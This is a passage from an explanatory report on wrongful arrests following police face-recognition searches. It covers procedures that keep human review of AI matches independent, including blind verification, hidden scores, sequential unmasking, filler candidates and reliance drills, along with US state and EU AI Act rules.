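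At least three other cases have become public, including Osorio's. In another, police in Reno, Nevada, arrested a man named Killinger. His lawyers say the arresting officer testified in January 2026 that such an arrest needed corroboration and that there had been none, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes the wrongful arrest of a 38-year-old man it calls "Nick". These cases bring the total to at least 17 people, or 18 with Lynch.

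Dillon's lawyers name Angela Lipps, among others. She lived in Tennessee, and police in Fargo, North Dakota, had her arrested in July 2025. Techdirt's *How AI Can Lead To False Arrests & Wrongful Convictions* (2026) also lists her as misidentified. In November, ID Tech reported that Fargo faced a lawsuit over an arrest linked to a face match.

Five of the 14, including Lipps and Dillon, lived far from the crime. Police in Louisiana obtained a warrant for Randal Quran Reid, who lived in Georgia and had never been to Louisiana. Maryland police had Kimberlee Williams arrested in Oklahoma, and the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office had Jalil Richardson brought from North Carolina and held him for nearly three months. A large gallery contains many people with no connection to the place where a crime happened, and a detective could notice that a candidate lives far away before holding a lineup. Distance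 is a reason to look for evidence that the candidate was there, though it doesn't prove innocence, since people travel.

The real number of wrongful arrests is probably higher than 17 or 18, because cases can take years to become public. Police in St. Louis arrested Christopher Gatlin in August 2021, but his case was not reported until January 2025. Kimberlee Williams's case took almost five years to become public. Many wrongful arrests from 2025 and 2026 may therefore still be unknown. If police hide their use of face recognition, as the Ohio brief alleges, some people will never learn that a search led to their arrest.

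These cases don't give an error rate either. According to the ACLU of Florida, FACES alone handles more than 8,000 searches a month. Dividing the known wrongful arrests by the number of searches would give a tiny, misleading figure, because many searches don't lead to an arrest. A useful rate would compare wrongful arrests with all arrests that followed a search, but there seems to be no national count of those arrests or of correct identifications.

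Suppose 1% of a year's searches in FACES led to an arrest, or 960 arrests. If one in 1,000 of those arrests was wrong, the system would lead to about one wrongful arrest a year in Florida. If one in 20 was wrong, it would lead to 48, and nearly all of them would have stayed out of the news. The known cases can't show which rate is closer to the truth. The Pinellas sheriff's office, which operates the system, may not know either. Dillon's lawyers believe it does no internal audits of the system's accuracy or of how other agencies use it.

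The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office was involved in several of the known cases. It ran the search for Dillon, arrested Richardson and "Nick", and was responsible for the disputed match of Lynch. Its officers may have been unusually careless with search results, or local lawyers and reporters may have looked harder for such cases there than elsewhere.

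## Procedures that make the human check independent

The experts who checked Mayfield's fingerprint knew that the FBI had already identified him, and the restaurant manager chose from a lineup built around a face the software had found. Several procedures keep reviewers from learning the earlier answer too soon, and others test whether reviewers notice when that answer is wrong. Some forensic laboratories already use these procedures, but there is little direct evidence of how well they work on ranked lists.

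### Hiding details, scores and order

The easiest measure is to remove information that doesn't help anyone compare two images. Gibb and Riemen report that examiners using the Dutch national police's fingerprint system see a candidate's print, file number and score, but no name, and don't work on marks from their own region. Stewart and Kukucka would also remove biographical details from face searches, because their participants so often picked the man with a criminal record. After the comparison, the investigator still needs to see any detail that clears a candidate, such as a prison sentence covering the date of the crime.

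Stewart and Kukucka also suggest hiding the scores and putting the candidates in random order. This should reduce false matches near the top of the list and make reviewers less likely to skip the bottom. Gibb and Riemen say the Dutch police are considering the same idea, and that it needs more research.

Examiners made more false identifications on some of Dror and Wertheim's shuffled lists, but they didn't know the lists were shuffled, so they could still have taken first place as a sign of a good match. An examiner who knows the order is random has no reason to do that, and the experiment doesn't show how such an examiner would perform.

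### What the order is worth

The main objection to shuffling is that the order carries information. When the right print is in the gallery, good software usually ranks it first. Suppose it does so 95% of the time and otherwise puts the print anywhere from 2nd to 20th place. An examiner who stops at the first match then needs about 1.5 comparisons on average, compared with 10.5 on a shuffled list.

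The extra work from shuffling is smaller across a whole caseload, because many lists don't contain the right print and the examiner has to go through all 20 candidates in either order. If 30% of lists contain it, 1,000 ranked lists take about 14,450 comparisons and 1,000 shuffled ones take about 17,150, or 19% more. A laboratory that requires a decision on every candidate does 20,000 comparisons either way, so shuffling takes no extra time.

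The order is also evidence. With the same figures, the top candidate has a 28.5% chance of being right before anyone looks at it, while each lower candidate has a chance of about 0.08%. Suppose an examiner who can't see the order accepts 90% of right candidates and 5% of wrong ones. An accepted candidate would then be right about 88% of the time if it was first on the list, but about 1.4% of the time if it was lower down. The real gap is probably narrower, because wrong candidates near the top look more like the mark and are easier to accept by mistake. Even so, a laboratory that never looked at the order would give both acceptances the same weight.

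### Recording a judgement first

Stewart and Kukucka propose an alternative that keeps this evidence. The reviewer compares the candidates without scores or ranks and records a decision. The software then reveals the scores, and the reviewer may change the decision but must document the change. The reviewer's judgement and the software's ranking can then be combined, as in the calculation above. If the reviewer had seen the ranking from the start, their judgement might already reflect it, and combining the two would then count the ranking twice.

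This doesn't recover the lost time, because the reviewer still works through a shuffled list. A laboratory could shuffle the software's top five, show those first, and then show the other 15 in random order. With the figures above, the examiner would reach a correct print after about 3.4 comparisons on average. The examiner would know that the first five were more likely to match, but not how the software ranked them within that group.

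Forensic scientists call the general approach linear sequential unmasking. The examiner first analyses the crime-scene evidence on its own, states how confident they are in the analysis, and only then sees the suspect's sample. After that, the examiner can make only limited changes to the analysis. The psychologist Itiel Dror, who helped to develop the procedure, notes in *Biased and Biasing* (2025) that the FBI laboratory emphasised this order more after the Mayfield error, partly because the Inspector General had found circular reasoning.

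The Dutch system enforces the order in software. An examiner labels the features in the crime scene mark green, yellow or red, from high to low confidence. The system shows the candidate's print only after the examiner has finished and locked this analysis. If the print then helps the examiner see another feature in the mark, the examiner adds it in blue. Anyone who reads the file later can see how many of the shared features the examiner found before seeing the print. A match with 12 shared features is better supported if two of them are blue than if seven are.

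A face reviewer could do something similar by describing the ears, scars and other marks in a surveillance still before opening the list of candidates. If the still shows too little to describe, the reviewer finds this out before seeing a convincing lookalike. This takes one careful analysis per still, however many candidates are on the list.

The evidence that sequencing protects people from bias is weak. For *Bias is persistent* (2024), Verena Oberlader and Bruno Verschuere gave 308 lay people a case description and asked them to rate an offender's risk on a standard scale. Irrelevant details biased the ratings, and putting the information in order of relevance did not prevent this. Kukucka and another researcher defended sequencing in a commentary, and Oberlader and Verschuere replied in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* (2025).

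*Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, a 2022 study of deaths from a single gunshot wound, found that participants who had first reached a conclusion from the autopsy changed it to fit the background story. The autopsy gave little evidence of whether such a death was suicide or murder, so participants relied mainly on the story, whatever order they received the information in. Showing reviewers the evidence before the background may therefore protect them least when the probe image is blurred and the background details are vivid. Recording the first judgement would at least let a supervisor see that the reviewer had changed it.

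Some software asks for the user's own answer before showing the AI's, a design that researchers call cognitive forcing. It targets over-reliance in general and can be used outside forensic laboratories. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several such designs on 199 people and found that they reduced over-reliance compared with showing explanations. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so staff may resist using them.

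A wrong verdict can still sway people who answer first, as the face-matching experiment with time limits showed. An interface that overwrites the first answer would also lose the record that makes sequential unmasking useful.

### A second reviewer who doesn't know the first answer

Many laboratories have a second examiner verify an identification, but the verifier often knows what the first examiner concluded. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, call this "worse than ineffective" because it makes one opinion look like two. They describe a 2023 proficiency test on fired bullets with a false positive rate of almost 20%. One examiner who made a false identification had asked a colleague to verify it, and the colleague, who knew the conclusion, agreed without discussion.

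Scurich and Albright found only one study of how verification affects firearms examiners, and it used European casework. The odds that the second examiner disagreed with the first were five times higher when the second didn't know the first's conclusion. For example, if second examiners who knew the conclusion disagreed in 2% of cases, those who didn't know it would disagree in about 9%. The difference was larger when the first examiner had the higher professional status. Nobody knew the right answers in these cases, so the study can't show whether the extra disagreements corrected errors or introduced them.

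The Houston Forensic Science Center, a public crime laboratory, began blind verification of firearms cases in November 2015. According to *Blind testing in firearms*, managers pick about one case a month and hide the first examiner's conclusions from the second. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* reports that the two examiners reached different conclusions about some of the evidence in eight of the first 40 cases. They discussed their reasons until they agreed, without needing a third examiner. Such a discussion could correct a mistake, but an examiner could also give in to a more senior colleague, so both original conclusions should stay in the file.

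Blind verification can catch an error only if the second examiner doesn't make it too. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) tested for shared errors among 169 examiners in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*. The non-matching pairs were difficult ones from searches of an FBI database of over 58 million people. No two examiners made the same false identification. This is encouraging, but the test produced very few false identifications, and an unusually close non-match can mislead several experts, as Mayfield's print did.

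The benefit for missed matches is clearer. Examiners wrongly excluded the right print in 7.5% of comparisons, and data from 72 of them suggest that a second, independent examiner would contradict about 81% of those exclusions. If every such disagreement led to the right answer, the miss rate would fall to about 1.4%. False identifications occurred in only 0.1% of comparisons of non-matching prints. A laboratory that verifies only its identifications therefore does not catch the more common error, though the rarer one can put an innocent person in prison.

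Checking every exclusion on a list of 20 would double the work. The Dutch police instead send a mark with no hit to another examiner, who marks it up again and repeats the search, for up to three rounds. When an examiner does report a hit, two others analyse the mark separately. If they disagree, three more examine it and discuss it, and the police adopt the most cautious opinion. A single mark can involve eight examiners. That last stage takes so much labour that the police first ask whether the case needs it. Often it doesn't, because other prints have already identified the same person.

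The Dutch verifiers are not completely blind. Their queue contains only marks with a reported hit, and after their analysis they see the one print that a colleague nominated, so they can easily guess what the colleague thought. Adding some pairs that a colleague had rejected would make the queue less revealing. In a face search, the second reviewer could get the whole list in a new order, without knowing which face, if any, the first reviewer chose. The Home Office instead tells its immigration staff to ask a colleague to confirm one face, which takes less time.

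### Adding people who can't be guilty

When a reviewer picks the wrong person from an ordinary list, usually nobody finds out. Stewart and Kukucka suggest adding faces of people known to be innocent, such as lookalikes who died before the crime. A reviewer who picks one of them has certainly made a mistake.

Rath, Rocha and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?*, tested the idea with fingerprints. Some participants compared a mark with the suspect's print alone, while others compared it with the suspect's print and three similar filler prints. Half the suspects were guilty. The software told participants whenever they chose a filler.

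| Participants and suspect | Matched the suspect's print, shown alone | Matched the suspect's print, shown with fillers |
|---|---|---|
| 347 students, guilty suspect | 67.7% | 38.5% |
| 347 students, innocent suspect | 35.7% | 13.2% |
| 105 forensic science students, guilty suspect | 66.5% | 44.9% |
| 105 forensic science students, innocent suspect | 29.9% | 9.7% |

The fillers protected innocent suspects, mostly by drawing wrong choices away from them. Matches to the suspect also became more trustworthy. Among the 347 students, the share that were correct rose from about 65% to 74%. But the participants missed many more guilty suspects, and "no match" became weaker evidence of innocence.

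When participants with fillers declared a match, their confidence exceeded their accuracy by 28 percentage points, while participants who saw one print had almost no gap. Rath and colleagues had expected the feedback to reduce overconfidence, but the participants with fillers did not become better calibrated as they received more of it. Choosing among four similar prints is harder than judging one, and the feedback evidently didn't make up for that. Professional examiners might respond differently.

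A face search already returns many candidates, so adding a few more would change the task less than it did for these students. Adding them could also help estimate how often reviewers accuse the wrong person in real casework. Suppose a list without the culprit has 16 living candidates and four dead ones, all equally similar to the probe. A reviewer who picks someone by mistake will pick a living person four times as often as a dead one. If reviewers chose dead people in 5 of 100 such searches, they probably chose innocent living people in about 20. The estimate works only if the dead candidates look as much like the probe as the others do, so they should come from the same software search.

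### Planted errors

An organisation can also test whether its staff notice AI mistakes by having a manager secretly put errors in the AI's output. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) call this a reliance drill in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, and compare it to the fake scam emails that companies send to their own employees.

For a face search, the manager could take an old case with a known answer, remove the right person from the list, and rank the most similar-looking stranger first with a high score. A bank could invent a harmless customer and assign them a high risk score with a plausible list of factors. An engineering team could replay a solved outage and put a code change that didn't cause it at the top of the list.

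Hunter and colleagues tell organisations to first choose what kind of mistake to plant in a drill, then assess how much harm it could do. After the drill, someone checks that the false answer has not spread. In police work, someone would have to intercept a false lead before a detective acted on it. Staff who fail the drill first get a warning, then training if they keep failing. If many fail, the organisation may need to change how it makes these decisions or stop using the tool.

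Failing a drill doesn't prove over-reliance, which Hunter and colleagues use to mean following an AI's advice on a problem the person would have solved better alone. Some false matches are hard to spot even for reviewers who see no score or verdict. To check for over-reliance, a police force would have to give the same altered list to other reviewers with the scores and order hidden, and compare the failure rates. It would also need to run many drills per person, since a reviewer who fails a quarter of the time still has about a 6% chance of passing ten in a row.

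The drills could make staff anxious, or so suspicious that they reject good advice. Hunter and colleagues also warn that people might switch to AI tools their employer doesn't monitor. They argue that drills should become standard practice but report no trial of them.

CSAFE (2025), an American research centre for forensic statistics, describes how quality staff at Houston's laboratory slipped 144 fake cases, containing 376 prints, into examiners' work over two years. The examiners decided which prints were good enough to search, ran them through the database and judged the results. Fake cases are similar to reliance drills, but staff leave the software's answer alone. They show that a busy laboratory can hide tests in its normal work. Except in toxicology, preparing the samples cost little compared with buying ordinary proficiency tests, although the laboratory spent a good deal on supplies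 at the start.

Keeping drills secret seems to matter. Undark (2026) reports that firearms examiners who knew they were being tested made fewer identifications and eliminations and called more comparisons inconclusive. An announced drill may therefore measure how carefully staff work during drills rather than how carefully they usually work.

### When a result is "only a lead"

Police rules mostly govern what happens after the review. Under the most common rule, a search result is an investigative lead and can't justify an arrest by itself. This rule concerns the check of the candidate and doesn't explain the rank or test the tool.

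Such a policy fails if it doesn't define how much other evidence is enough. An officer can satisfy it with a lineup built around the candidate, as in the Dillon case, or with a colleague's opinion of the same two photographs. A fact that fits thousands of people, such as living in the right city, would also count. A useful definition would require evidence that comes from outside the search and connects this particular person to the crime.

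The wording of a lead can also encourage people to confirm it. Scurich and Albright give an example from the American network that links cartridge cases from different crimes. Its reports state that a lead "must be confirmed by a trained firearms examiner". The network presumably means that an examiner has to check the lead, but "confirmed" specifies only one result, a match. The instruction "Compare these items and report whether they match" would allow either answer.

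### Detroit and the states

Detroit's 2024 settlement with Williams bars police from arresting someone based only on a face-search match and a lineup. Police may not hold the lineup unless independent and reliable evidence already links the person to the crime. The settlement also requires training and an audit of past cases in which a face search helped police obtain an arrest warrant.

Requiring independent evidence before the lineup makes a large difference. In the earlier lineup example, a witness's choice raised the chance that a face search candidate was guilty only from 27% to 33%. If independent evidence had first raised that chance to 80%, the same choice would raise it to about 84%, and nearly all of the increase would come from that evidence. The settlement mainly improves the check of the candidate, though the audit could also show how often searches in Detroit had gone wrong.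 The settlement binds only Detroit's police, and officers still have to judge which evidence is reliable.

Under Alabama's 2022 law, a match can't be the only basis for probable cause. Unlike Indiana's rule, this doesn't solve the lineup problem. Maryland's 2024 law requires additional evidence that police obtained independently. A court could read "independently" as excluding a lineup that depends on the search, but the word doesn't require that reading.

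Virginia's 2022 law bars police from using a match to establish probable cause in a warrant application. This could backfire if officers leave out the search and present only the witness's choice, because the judge would not learn that the search had produced the suspect. The law could avoid this by requiring officers to disclose the search but not counting it toward probable cause.

Virginia also requires the software to have found the right person at least 98% of the time in a NIST test, with little variation between demographic groups. Leading algorithms easily pass that test on good photographs, but this is little evidence of how well they work on a blurred still. Washington State's 2020 law goes further by requiring agencies to test a system under operational conditions before using it for decisions that seriously affect people.

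### The European rules

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act explicitly names automation bias. It requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output produced". An on-screen warning might be enough to comply, but in the face-matching experiments a warning did not stop wrong labels from misleading students.

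The same article has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with suitable competence and training have separately verified and confirmed it. The Act does not require the second person to be unaware of the first one's conclusion, so two officers could meet the rule without making independent judgements. EU or national law can also waive the requirement as disproportionate for police, border, migration and asylum authorities, which are the authorities most likely to use these systems.

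Another provision, in Article 26, does apply to police who search recorded images. It bars them from making a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone based only on the system's output. This is a legally binding lead-only rule, but it also doesn't specify what other evidence is enough.

The Act covers the other checks less directly. Providers of high-risk systems must state how accurate their systems are, which helps a buyer judge the tool but doesn't show how well it performs on a particular force's images. People affected by certain decisions can ask what part the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were, but they don't have to be told why one candidate ranked above another.

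These duties largely don't apply to banks' fraud tools, because the Act's high-risk category for credit scoring exempts systems that detect financial fraud. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date the duties would start. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as face search, so anyone relying on the duties needs to check which date applies.
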